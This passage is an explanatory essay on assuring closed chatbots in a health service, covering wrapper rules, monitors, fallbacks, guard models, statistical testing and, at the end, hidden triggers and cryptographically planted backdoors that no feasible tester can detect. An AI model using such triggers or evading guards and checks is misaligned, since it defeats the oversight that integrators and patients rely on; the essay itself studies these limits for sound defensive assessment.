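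Both experiments used invented faults, which may not resemble those of a real component. They also had advantages that a chatbot's integrator lacks. A boiler signal has a normal value to return to, and three sensors can measure the same pressure, but a patient's question about a rash has no normal answer.

### A wrapper for the health service

Plenty of what passes between the health service and its three chatbots is still as easy to check as a pressure reading. Suppose the service wraps all three and keeps one log of every conversation. It might start with these constraints:

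| Constraint | What the wrapper needs in order to check it | Action if a message breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The booking bot receives only a clinic, date or time, whichever it has just asked for | The message and the log | Hold the message and ask the patient again |
| No booking or cancellation goes ahead without the patient's confirmation | The log | Hold the message and ask for confirmation |
| No booking request goes out twice | The log and the appointments list | Look up the appointment before sending anything |
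| Every reply from the medicines bot matches one that the pharmacists approved | A copy of the approved replies | Withhold the reply and pass the question to a pharmacist |
| Once a conversation includes anything from the patient's record, none of it goes to the general assistant | The log | Send the patient to a nurse |
| The general assistant's charges stay under a daily limit | The log and the supplier's prices | Offer a fixed menu until the next day |
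| The general assistant never states a dose | The message and a list of medicines and units | Withhold the reply and put the question to the medicines bot |
| The patient gets some reply within 15 seconds | A clock | Show the menu and a telephone number |

The constraint on the medicines bot is unusually strong because the pharmacists wrote its replies in advance. The bot can't invent a reply, but it can still give an approved reply that answers the wrong question. The constraint on doses is much weaker, because a wrapper can detect "500 mg" in a reply but will probably miss "just take two instead of one".

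One broken rule may be an accident, so a wrapper can start with a mild response and take more drastic action if the problem continues, which Van der Meulen and colleagues call multi-level recovery. The health service's wrapper might withhold a single reply that states a dose, then take the general assistant out of service after the tenth such reply in an hour. Restarting a component needs more care because it erases the component's memory. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest that a wrapper could store the earlier inputs and replay them after a restart, but replaying a conversation to the booking bot could repeat every booking made in it.

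The integrator also has to decide how to combine several checks. One way is to give each check a weight, add up the weights of those that raise an alarm, and block the message if the total reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, found this pattern in a supplier's introductory documentation, with a threshold of 0.6. A message judged 85% likely to be a request for someone's password or other credentials scored only 0.38, so it was not blocked.

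Zabolotnii compared such scores with hard rules, under which any single alarm blocks the action. The test used 174 file changes that an AI coding agent might propose, 87 faulty and 87 harmless. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the same threshold of 0.6, the score let through 80 of the 87 faulty changes. The hard rules let through seven at first, and none after Zabolotnii extended the checks. A score with better settings did exactly as well as the hard rules. For yes-or-no checks, Zabolotnii proves that the two methods always agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any one alarm then blocks the action. In that case, the integrator might as well use hard rules.

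The wrapper's rules cover only messages that pass through it. If a receptionist still opens the booking bot in its old window, or the general assistant searches the web from its supplier's servers, the wrapper has no record of it.

### Why some rules are enforceable

The table leaves out the rules that patients would probably care about most, such as that every answer be true and right for the person who asked. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) explains part of the reason. The paper covers monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, not about what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

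A rule that such a monitor can enforce must meet three conditions. Applied to a conversation, they are:

1. The conversation alone is enough to decide whether it breaks the rule. Other conversations, real or possible, don't matter.
2. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If the conversation so far is unacceptable, it remains unacceptable whatever follows.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. If a whole conversation is unacceptable, some opening part of it already is.

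Computer scientists call rules that meet all three conditions safety properties, which roughly means that some specified bad thing never happens. The term is narrower than "safety" in ordinary speech. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it refuses every message in the second. The health service's rule about patient records works the same way. Basin (2012) also gives history-dependent access rules as an example of what monitors can enforce. Monitors placed one after another enforce all their rules together, so the health service can write and test each constraint separately.

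Some sensible rules fail the first condition. Suppose the health service wants to stop an outside supplier from working out which patients have HIV. Whether a pattern of messages reveals this depends on what messages other patients send, so the wrapper can't judge it from a single conversation. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as sending that supplier nothing from the sexual health clinic. As Schneider points out, a stricter rule may also forbid acceptable behaviour. A wrapper could satisfy every rule of this kind by blocking everything, but it would then be useless.

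Slow effects on a user raise a similar difficulty. A patient might come to rely on the general assistant and put off seeing a doctor for months. Each conversation could be acceptable, and the log would not show the delay. To blame the assistant, the health service would also need to know what the patient would have done without it.

Harmful omissions often fail the second condition. For example, a rule might require that a patient with a fever be told at some point when to seek help. The wrapper can never detect a violation of this rule, because the next reply could still supply the advice. In Schneider's treatment of availability, the unenforceable rule that nobody waits forever becomes enforceable once it sets a maximum wait. Similarly, the health service can require every reply that mentions fever to end with a fixed paragraph of advice, though this works only for omissions that somebody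 has thought of.

A monitor can't enforce the rule "No reply contains a false statement" for most statements, because it needs a test that a computer can carry out at each step, and for most statements no such test exists. The rule does meet all three conditions, since a false statement appears at a definite moment and later replies can't undo it. In *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can validate the correctness of a conversational system objectively, because its inputs and outputs are language that needs interpretation.

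A wrapper can check particular facts against trusted data, one at a time. For example, it can compare a clinic's opening hours with an official list, provided it can recognise the claim in the reply. It is harder to check whether a reply is clinically appropriate, because a true statement can still be dangerous. A correct account of the usual dose of ibuprofen may harm a patient with kidney disease, and the wrapper may have no record of the disease.

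### What takes over when a chatbot is stopped

When a wrapper blocks a reply, the patient still needs an answer. The standard engineering arrangement for this is called runtime assurance. A monitor watches a component that nobody fully trusts, and a switch transfers control to a simpler, trusted fallback when the component approaches a limit. Engineers can concentrate on proving that the monitor, switch and fallback work, which is much easier than proving the same of the complicated component.

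Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, which include a monitor with an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. In the health service, the environmental guard could check whether staff have approved the general assistant for that kind of conversation. The health guard could check whether the assistant is responding normally, and the behaviour guard could check its replies. The switch also has to act in time. If a reply appears word by word, the patient may read the dangerous part before the wrapper has checked it, so the wrapper has to hold back the whole reply until the check is complete.

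A boiler's burner can be turned off as a last resort, but a conversation has no equally safe "off" state. A patient who describes chest pain and gets the reply "I can't help with that" is still in danger, and may take the reply to mean that the pain isn't urgent. There is also no simple, trusted program that can answer everything a patient might ask. If there were, the health service could use it instead of the general assistant.

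The fallback therefore has to do a smaller job than the chatbot it replaces. For bookings, it can be a form or a telephone line, and for medicines, a pharmacist. For everything else, the health service could list its own approved pages and offer a nurse. If no nurse is on duty at night, it could show a fixed message with the emergency number. When the wrapper switches to the fallback, the service can then guarantee that the patient promptly sees approved text and a way to reach a person, which the law may require anyway, but it can't guarantee an answer to the question.

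Staff are a useful fallback only if they have time to review requests. In Zabolotnii's scheme, human review counts only if a qualified reviewer can finish it before the deadline. If nobody can, the system must hold the action or stop, and never approve by default. An approval also lapses if the approved material changes before the action. Zabolotnii acknowledges that stopping can do harm, for example by delaying care. That is a strong reason to set a short deadline for prescription requests and make somebody responsible for the queue.

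### Limiting what a component can do

A wrapper can prevent some kinds of harm without judging the chatbot's words. If the general assistant has no account on the appointments system, it can't cancel an appointment, whatever it or the patient writes. This guarantee depends on ordinary access control, which the health service's own staff can inspect and test, and it still holds if the supplier replaces the model. A check that relied on the assistant's wording to detect unwanted cancellations would have to handle every possible phrasing.

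The booking bot needs an account, but the account's permissions can be narrow. It might allow changes only to the logged-in patient's appointments, and only one change per confirmation. With those limits, any undiscovered fault in the old script could at most disrupt that patient's appointments.

Newer software applies the same principle to AI agents by checking each request to use a tool against fixed rules about the tool's name and the request's details. Zabolotnii regards this check as a real guarantee, but only at the boundary it controls. A permitted request may still be based on outdated information, such as last month's list of a patient's medicines.

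The check also has to examine what a request will actually do. In Zabolotnii's test, a simple checker read only the file path that the agent declared. It allowed all 12 changes in which a harmless-looking path linked to a forbidden location. Likewise, the health service should confirm a cancellation by checking the appointments list, rather than relying on the bot's message. It also should not let a language model choose the permissions. Zabolotnii cites a study in which leading models, asked to work out which permissions a task needed, left out necessary ones and granted unused or sensitive ones.

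None of this prevents harm from advice alone. An assistant with no permissions can still tell a patient to double a dose.

### Guard models and rare dangers

Many integrators use a guard model, a second AI model that classifies messages as acceptable or unacceptable, to catch dangerous advice phrased in ordinary language. It may recognise "just take two instead of one" as a dose, which a search for numbers and units would miss. The guard is often a closed, rented service too, so the integrator has another black box to assess, and it may share some of the chatbot's errors. Determined users can also find ways to defeat guards.

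Even in ordinary use, a guard that looks accurate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the general assistant gives a dangerous answer in 100 of 100,000 conversations, and the guard catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless conversations. The guard then catches 95 dangerous answers, misses 5, and raises 1,998 false alarms among the other 99,900 conversations. Only about one in 22 of its 2,093 alarms is real.

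More generally, if a share p of conversations is dangerous, the guard catches a share c of those, and it flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

When danger is rare, p is tiny and the result depends mostly on f, the rate of false alarms. The table shows the result under different assumptions.

| Dangerous, per 100,000 | Share caught | Harmless share flagged | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
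|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 2% | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 80% | 0.5% | 20 | about 500 | 14% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.2% | 5 | about 200 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 50 | 1,980 | 32% |

The second row shows what might happen if the health service made the same guard less sensitive. It would avoid about 1,500 false alarms, but 15 more dangerous answers would reach patients. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe the same trade-off for older wrappers. Designers can choose which kind of error to reduce, but they usually don't know how often each kind will occur.

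False alarms also take up staff time. If a nurse spent five minutes on each of the 2,093 alarms, they would take 174 hours a month, more than a full-time job. Checking every reply separately would raise more false alarms. With an independent 2% chance of a false alarm on each reply, the guard would flag about 18% of harmless ten-reply conversations.

Published tests can make a wrapper's blocks look more accurate than they would be in ordinary use, because the tests often contain far more dangerous material. Half the changes in Zabolotnii's main test were faulty. After Zabolotnii extended the hard rules, they blocked all 87 faulty changes and two harmless ones, so 98% of the blocks were justified. If only one change in a thousand were faulty, about 4% of the blocks would be justified at the same error rates. The 4% figure is only an illustration, since Zabolotnii's harmless changes were not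 a sample of real ones.

Guard models can also differ widely in how much they catch, as the language models that checked agent cards did, so the health service has to measure a guard on its own conversations. It could run the guard for a month without letting it block anything, and have nurses read every conversation it flags to get a good estimate of the false alarms.

Misses are much harder to measure. In the example, the guard leaves 97,907 conversations unflagged, and only five of them are dangerous. Nurses would have to read nearly 20,000 unflagged conversations to expect to find one miss.

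An easier method is to plant dangerous answers and count how many the guard catches, as the boiler researchers did with faulty signals. The result depends heavily on who writes the planted answers. After Zabolotnii improved the hard rules using the original test cases, they let through none of the 87 faulty changes. Zabolotnii then had another company's AI model write new cases from a description of the rules, without showing it the checks or the earlier cases. The same rules let through 35 of its 79 faulty changes. Excluding test errors and changes the checks weren't meant to cover, the rules still missed 16 of 62, about a quarter. The score with its best settings missed exactly the same cases, because no way of combining checks can make up for a missing one.

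Zabolotnii would therefore let a guard model's verdict restrict what a system does but never authorise an action that a fixed rule forbids. In the health service, the guard can withhold a reply that has passed every constraint in the table, but can't release one that has failed any of them. People who did not write the constraints should write the planted answers.

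## What testing from outside can show

Testing can estimate how often a chatbot goes wrong in ordinary use, which a wrapper's rules cannot do. Black-box access is enough, because the estimate requires only a set of inputs and a pass-or-fail judgment on each output.

Suppose a chatbot fails in a share p of conversations. It passes one randomly chosen conversation with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row and just under a 1% chance of passing 4,603. A worse chatbot has even less chance. If a chatbot does pass 4,603 tests, either its failure rate is below one in 1,000 or it has had a run of luck with a probability of less than 1%. Statisticians describe this as 99% confidence in the lower failure rate. After n passes and no failures,

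confidence that the failure rate is below p = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For small p, 99% confidence takes about 4.6/p passes and 95% confidence takes about 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failures it allows per 100,000 conversations | Passes for 95% confidence | Passes for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
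| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 300,000 | about 460,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Even one failure in 1,000 conversations would mean 100 failures a month for the health service. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 4.6 million test conversations, as many as the service handles in nearly four years. If a nurse needs five minutes to judge each conversation, 4,603 tests take about ten weeks of full-time work, and 4.6 million take more than 200 years.

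Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a test of this kind on software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility had a simulator that could produce realistic emergencies, and the software had to handle 5,000 of them without a failure. The target could be as lenient as one failure in 1,000 emergencies because a simpler system, without software, served as a backup. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating 99% confidence that the software meets the target as near-certainty. In the remaining 1%, the failure rate is above the target, and the test doesn't show by how much.

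### What one failure costs

If a test fails, the health service can continue testing, but it needs more passes to make the same claim. By Littlewood and Wright's figures, it needs 6,636 tests in total if one fails, 8,403 if two fail and 18,779 if nine fail.

A nuclear regulator would not license software with a known fault, so engineers must fix the fault and start another test. An integrator can't fix a closed chatbot, but it can add a constraint to the wrapper or ask the supplier for a new version. Either way, it then has a changed system to test. Littlewood and Wright argue that an early failure should count against the repaired system too. After a failure on the 1,000th test, they would require 5,635 further passes, about a thousand more than the original test required. Repeating the original test until the chatbot passes proves little, because a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 conversations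 has a 63% chance of passing the whole test at least once in 100 attempts.

Good chatbots also have difficulty passing the test. One that fails once in 2,000 conversations has half the target failure rate, but only a 10% chance of passing all 4,603 tests. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 44,000 conversations.

### Matching real use

These figures apply only to the mix of questions the tests were drawn from. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail. Awkward questions are good for finding faults, but the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running, so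 removing a hundred of them would prevent about one failure every 50 years.

A language model's accuracy also depends on the mix of questions it gets. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. It would be right about 87% of the time if nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the easier set, but only about 73% of the time if half did.

The health service can draw its tests at random from last month's log, keeping the patients' own spelling. Tidying the questions would change the profile, and even small changes can affect the answers. The college bot found the free food only when the question contained a typing mistake. Zhao also cites an experiment in which one older open model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points depending on the prompt's format. Logs also go out of date, because once patients learn that a single box answers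 everything, they will ask it things they never asked the old booking page.

A low overall failure rate can hide a high one for a small group. If 1% of conversations are in Polish, about 46 of 4,603 random tests will be in Polish. If all 46 pass, the health service can be 99% confident only that the failure rate in Polish is below about 10%.

Testers can reduce the number of tests by concentrating on questions that are likely to cause failures, then weighting each result by how common the question is in real use (the operational profile). Kim, Gu, Tiwari and colleagues automated the search for such questions in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). They found that models with indistinguishable benchmark scores can have substantially different failure rates. If the operational profile is inaccurate, the weights will be too, and the search can still miss a rare question that causes a failure.

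### Long conversations

Littlewood and Wright thought it reasonable to treat the reactor tests as independent because real emergencies are far apart and the system restarts between them. Replies in a conversation, however, depend on earlier ones. If the general assistant misunderstands a patient's condition in its second reply, the next eight may be wrong for the same reason. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing a number of independent future tasks without failure, and it excludes long-context and agentic work, in which each task depends on the ones before it.

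The simplest remedy is to count a whole conversation as one test and start each conversation afresh. Suppose the health service collects 4,603 good replies from about 460 conversations of ten replies each. If the replies in each conversation succeed or fail together, the evidence supports only a failure rate below one in 100, not one in 1,000. A failure rate per reply can also make a chatbot seem more reliable than it is over a whole conversation. If one reply in 1,000 is bad, and the errors are independent, about one ten-reply conversation in 100 contains a bad reply.

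Whole conversations are harder to test. A patient's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply, so the health service can't test a new chatbot just by replaying old conversations. It needs people or another language model to play the patients, and they have to behave as real patients do.

Starting afresh also hides faults that build up over time. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program with a counter that overflows at 65,536. It passes 65,535 tests and is then certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February, so it can run from March 2016 for 35,040 hours without a failure and break the next day. They conclude that the usual statistical models make unwarranted assumptions about software. A defender of those models could correctly answer that a test period without a 29 February did not match real use, but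 the tester has to know that the date matters. Without the booking bot's code, the health service can't know which dates or counters matter.

### Random answers and close variants

A generative assistant may answer the same question correctly today and wrongly tomorrow, so one correct answer does not show that it will always get that question right. The formula still applies if each test uses a newly drawn question and counts whatever answer the assistant gives, because p then includes the chance of a wrong answer to a question it sometimes gets right.

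*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers collected many answers to the same prompts at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. About 94.6% of answers were acceptable at temperature 0 and 92.4% at temperature 1, and harmful answers occurred at every setting. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 5.4% of the time, three tries will produce no harmful answers in 85% of cases.

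In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They assembled 136 questions with three close variants of each, 544 in all, and put every one to 18 models six times. They then calculated how often a model would be right every time if asked all four versions of a question four times each. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

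Astra's single-try score was 97.8%. At that rate, sixteen independent attempts would all succeed only about 70% of the time. Astra did better than that because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong repeatedly. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions that it got right only some of the time. When one of the 12 best models failed on a group of four versions, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right every time. A correct answer to one wording is therefore limited evidence that the model will answer another wording correctly.

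Patients would not see failures at these rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. About 91% of people's answers to the 136 original questions were correct. The health service could still use the method. Pharmacists could write three variants of each of a hundred common questions about medicines, and the service could ask the chatbot every version several times.

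### Automated judges

A person or program must judge whether each answer passes. If the judge notices only half of all failures, 4,603 passes support the claim that the failure rate is below one in 500, rather than below one in 1,000. If the judge never notices a certain kind of failure, such as a plausible but outdated dose, no number of tests will reveal it.

People judge some answers poorly. Zhao cites a study in which participants overlooked some of the models' errors, particularly on difficult questions. Language models are much cheaper judges, but they can be biased towards longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own answers. They may also make the same errors as the chatbot.

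Kelly and colleagues had a Google model mark the answers, then used an Anthropic model to check those marked wrong. Only about 3% of these were possibly correct. This check can find good answers marked wrong, but the more dangerous mistake in failure-free testing is a bad answer marked right, which can be found only by checking the answers that passed.

The health service can test its judge with the same formula. If pharmacists write 459 bad answers that resemble real ones, and the judge catches them all, the service can be 99% confident that the judge misses fewer than one in 100 bad answers of that kind. False alarms mostly take up time, because a pharmacist has to review each one. A judge that wrongly fails one good answer in 200 would produce about 23 false alarms in 4,603 tests. The service also has to decide before testing whether "I can't help with that" counts as a failure.

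### Updates restart the count

The passes count only for the version that produced them. For Zhao, a version includes the model, its standing instructions, its filters, the documents it looks up and the routing. If the supplier changes any of these, the integrator may not know, and if the integrator does know, it needs a reason to believe the old results still apply. Slow judging makes this worse. If one nurse takes ten weeks to judge 4,603 conversations, a chatbot that its supplier updates every month will change during the test.

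### The limits described in 1993

For aircraft software, this kind of testing is impractical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed, which is more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs as they appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the records of six programs and estimated that finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

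Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a simple rule. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program, and it runs for t hours without failing, it has an even chance of failing within the next t hours. The same reasoning applies to conversations. After 4,603 passes, the general assistant has an even chance of failing within the next 4,600 or so, which is less than two days of the health service's traffic. Its chance of getting through a month without a failure is about 4%. This is consistent with 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000, because even a much lower rate produces failures over a month of traffic.

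A developer's record is also evidence. If the same methods have produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that the next one succeeds is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. Combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but the improvement isn't dramatic.

Twenty years on, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the remaining doubts were mainly about whether the test equipment and the judge could be trusted. Similarly, a language model can play 4.6 million patients to test a chatbot, but the result depends on how well it imitates patients and how well the judge marks the chatbot's answers.

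They also clarified that the 1993 paper set no fixed limit on the reliability anyone could credibly claim, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Other writers had commonly misread the paper as setting one, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. For chatbots, a determined integrator could support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, and perhaps one in 10,000. Such a rate could be good enough for questions about opening hours but not for questions about doses.

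### "Proven in use"

An old chatbot may already have had more conversations than any tester could stage. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has an annex on using a component's history as evidence, often called a "proven in use" argument. The annex applies the same arithmetic to past use as to testing, so 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 requires about 46,000 failure-free demands.

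Daniels and Tudor require the same software version on the same hardware, an identical operational profile, and an effective system for recording faults. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* considers the guidance "all but inapplicable in most cases" and rejects relaxing the conditions slightly in return for slightly less confidence. Software has many sharp choice points, so a small change in its inputs can completely change its behaviour.

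The health service's booking bot is an unusually good candidate, since it has run unchanged on the same server for years. Suppose it has handled 1.2 million bookings with no recorded failure. If the records are complete, the service can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 260,000. But patients who came on the wrong day may have blamed themselves, and receptionists may have corrected mistakes without noting them. If only one failure in 20 was recorded, the limit rises to about one in 13,000. The service could estimate the share of failures recorded by comparing a sample of old conversations with the appointments the bot made.

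Building the bot into a larger system can also make its history irrelevant, because a wrapper now writes the messages that people used to type. The history is still relevant if the wrapper sends the same kinds of message in similar proportions, which is another reason to let through only a clinic, a date or a time. It doesn't cover a new clinic or an unfamiliar date format. It also provides no evidence about the wrapper itself, which may still book the wrong date.

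The two hosted bots have no comparable record, because their suppliers can change them. The general assistant's supplier may cite hundreds of millions of conversations, but these would cover other people's questions and several versions of the product, and nobody would have checked most of the answers.

### Starting from prior evidence

An integrator who already has good evidence about a component may need fewer tests. Bayesian inference combines the test results with a prior, which describes what an assessor believes before the tests. A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and few assessors can justify one.

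Conservative Bayesian inference needs less. As Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε. The goal is usually much stricter than b, the limit that the assessor wants to demonstrate. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the most pessimistic. In that worst case, the failure rate is either exactly ε, with probability θ, or just above b. After n independent passes,

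confidence that the failure rate is below b = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

The table applies this to a limit of one in 1,000 and a goal of one in 10,000. For comparison, the simple formula requires 4,603 passes.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Passes for 99% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5,103 |
| 75% | 3,883 |
| 90% | 2,663 |
| 95% | 1,834 |
| 99% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence can cut the number of tests by about half. Weak evidence, treated this cautiously, requires more tests than the simple formula does. The reduction is similar for stricter limits, so even with 90% confidence that the system meets a goal of one failure in ten million, it would still have to pass about 2.7 million tests to demonstrate a limit of one in a million.

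The prior evidence must concern this version of the component in this kind of use, support a goal stricter than the limit, and be separate from the tests used in the formula. Design documents, a mathematical proof or the supplier's results on similar questions might qualify. An integrator with black-box access usually has none of these unless the supplier provides them, and a good reputation does not justify 90% confidence in a particular number.

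Salako and Zhao also show that passing more tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000 and wants to show that it is no higher than one in 10,000, but suspects that the test results may be linked. Confidence rises at first and then falls, because a very long run of passes suggests that the tests are too easy or that the judge is missing failures.

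If the component might have no faults, confidence doesn't fall in this way, but it can stop rising. By their formula, an assessor who is 70% confident that the component is perfect, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the results are linked, can never become more than about 88% confident. This could apply to a short script, which might conceivably be perfect, but not to a generative assistant, which has faults.

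Failures greatly increase the amount of testing this method requires. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) compares the method with a common, less cautious prior. It finds that after a few failures the conservative method requires roughly ten times as many tests as that prior does, and that under some prior beliefs no number of later passes is enough. The general assistant will probably fail at least once in several thousand conversations, so the health service should not count on this method to shorten its testing.

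## Behaviour that outside testing can miss

A chatbot can pass thousands of tests and still fail many users if the questions it handles badly are rare in the tests but common in use. A trigger is an input or context that changes how a component behaves. People plant some triggers on purpose, but many arise by accident.

Suppose the health service tests its general assistant in June on conversations drawn at random from May's log. Only one of May's 100,000 conversations mentions flu vaccination, so the assistant may pass every test even though it gets the rules on free vaccination wrong half the time. In October, a fifth of all conversations are about flu, and the assistant gives about 10,000 patients wrong information that month.

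Dialect can have the same effect. In parts of northern England, "I've been badly" means "I've been ill". If the health service opens its first clinic there, many of the new patients may write sentences like that every day, but the old log will contain almost none. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a similar example of a self-driving car whose test data include little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

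### How much random tests can miss

Srivastava puts a number on the problem by imagining two chatbots. One is safe. The other gives identical results except on trigger inputs, where it does worse. A tester has to estimate a chatbot's average loss in real use, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst outcome), without any sample of real use. Four quantities matter:

- ε is the probability that a test contains the trigger.
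- δ is the probability that a conversation in real use contains it.
- L is the loss gap, meaning how much higher the average loss is on trigger inputs than on others.
- m is the number of random tests.

However the tester turns the results into an estimate, for at least one of the two chatbots

average error of the estimate ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof has three main steps:

1. In real use, the unsafe chatbot's average loss is higher than the safe one's by at least δL.
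2. The probability that none of the m tests contains the trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When that happens, both chatbots produce the same results.
3. The tester then has to give both the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. The paper's proof uses a rougher calculation that guarantees only half of this, hence the 4 in the formula.

In the flu example, ε is 1 in 100,000, δ is 0.2 and L is 0.5. After 10,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that the tester has seen no flu questions, and the average error is at least about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points if the loss is the share of conversations that go wrong. The true difference between the two chatbots is 10 percentage points.

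| Random tests | Chance that none contains the trigger | Average error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.009 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.001 |

The trigger first appears after 100,000 tests on average, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300,000.

Passing 10,000 tests would justify 99% confidence that the assistant fails in fewer than one in 2,000 conversations like those in May. That confidence would not extend to October, when the assistant fails in one in ten conversations.

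### Testers who choose their questions

Good testers don't only sample at random. They follow up odd answers and try things they suspect will go wrong. Srivastava has a second theorem for testers who choose each question in the light of earlier replies, and its bound is much weaker:

average error of the estimate ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε).

The proof uses triggers with no pattern. A mathematical function spreads them over all possible inputs, so that every question has the same chance ε of being one, whatever the tester has learned so far, and skill doesn't help to find them. But on average they are just as rare in real use as in testing, so δ no longer appears in the formula. With the numbers from the flu example, the guaranteed error is about one in a million, some 20,000 times smaller than before, and the health service would get one extra wrong answer every two months.

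The theorem therefore doesn't show that a skilled tester will miss a trigger that is common in use. Real triggers usually have a pattern, such as a topic or a season, and a tester who knows the subject can look for it. For example, a pharmacist who considers the time of year would think to test questions about flu in June. If the assistant has an independent 50% chance of getting each flu question wrong, five questions have a 97% chance of exposing the fault. Random testing would need 300,000 tests for a similar chance of meeting the topic once.

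Last October's log would also help. Srivastava's tester has no records of real use, but an integrator with an old chatbot may have years of them. The first theorem is most relevant to changes that are missing from the log and that nobody has anticipated, such as a new clinic, a newly licensed medicine or a drug recall.

### Triggers that only one person can use

A trigger can be almost absent from tests yet present in every real message if someone with a secret key writes the real messages. Srivastava's third result relies on a trapdoor one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse without the key. Each message has two parts, and the chatbot misbehaves only if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Random pairs almost never match, but someone with the key can work out a matching second part for any first part, so ε is almost zero while δ is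 1. No tester with a feasible amount of computing power can then distinguish the safe chatbot from the unsafe one noticeably better than by guessing at random.

This result depends on the strong condition that the tester cannot do even the easy calculation. Otherwise the tester could pick a second part, calculate the first, and send the pair. Srivastava argues that the condition fits a check hidden inside a model's weights but not one that outsiders can call. The result also requires someone to prepare the messages in real use, since patients would not type a matching pair by accident. The theorem concerns sabotage and does not apply to flu questions or dialects.

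Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, had already described a method that works without that condition. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program on its own past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with its key change the program's decision. The company could then sell customers a service that alters a few digits of the amount they ask for, so that the bank always approves their loans.

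The mechanism uses digital signatures, which a secret key produces and a public key checks. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the original program and treats part of each application as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check sets the decision; otherwise the original program's decision stands.

The bank can find a bad decision only by submitting a valid signature, which it would have to forge without the secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, as much of modern cryptography assumes, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the two programs differ. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help, because a signature for one application is not valid for another.

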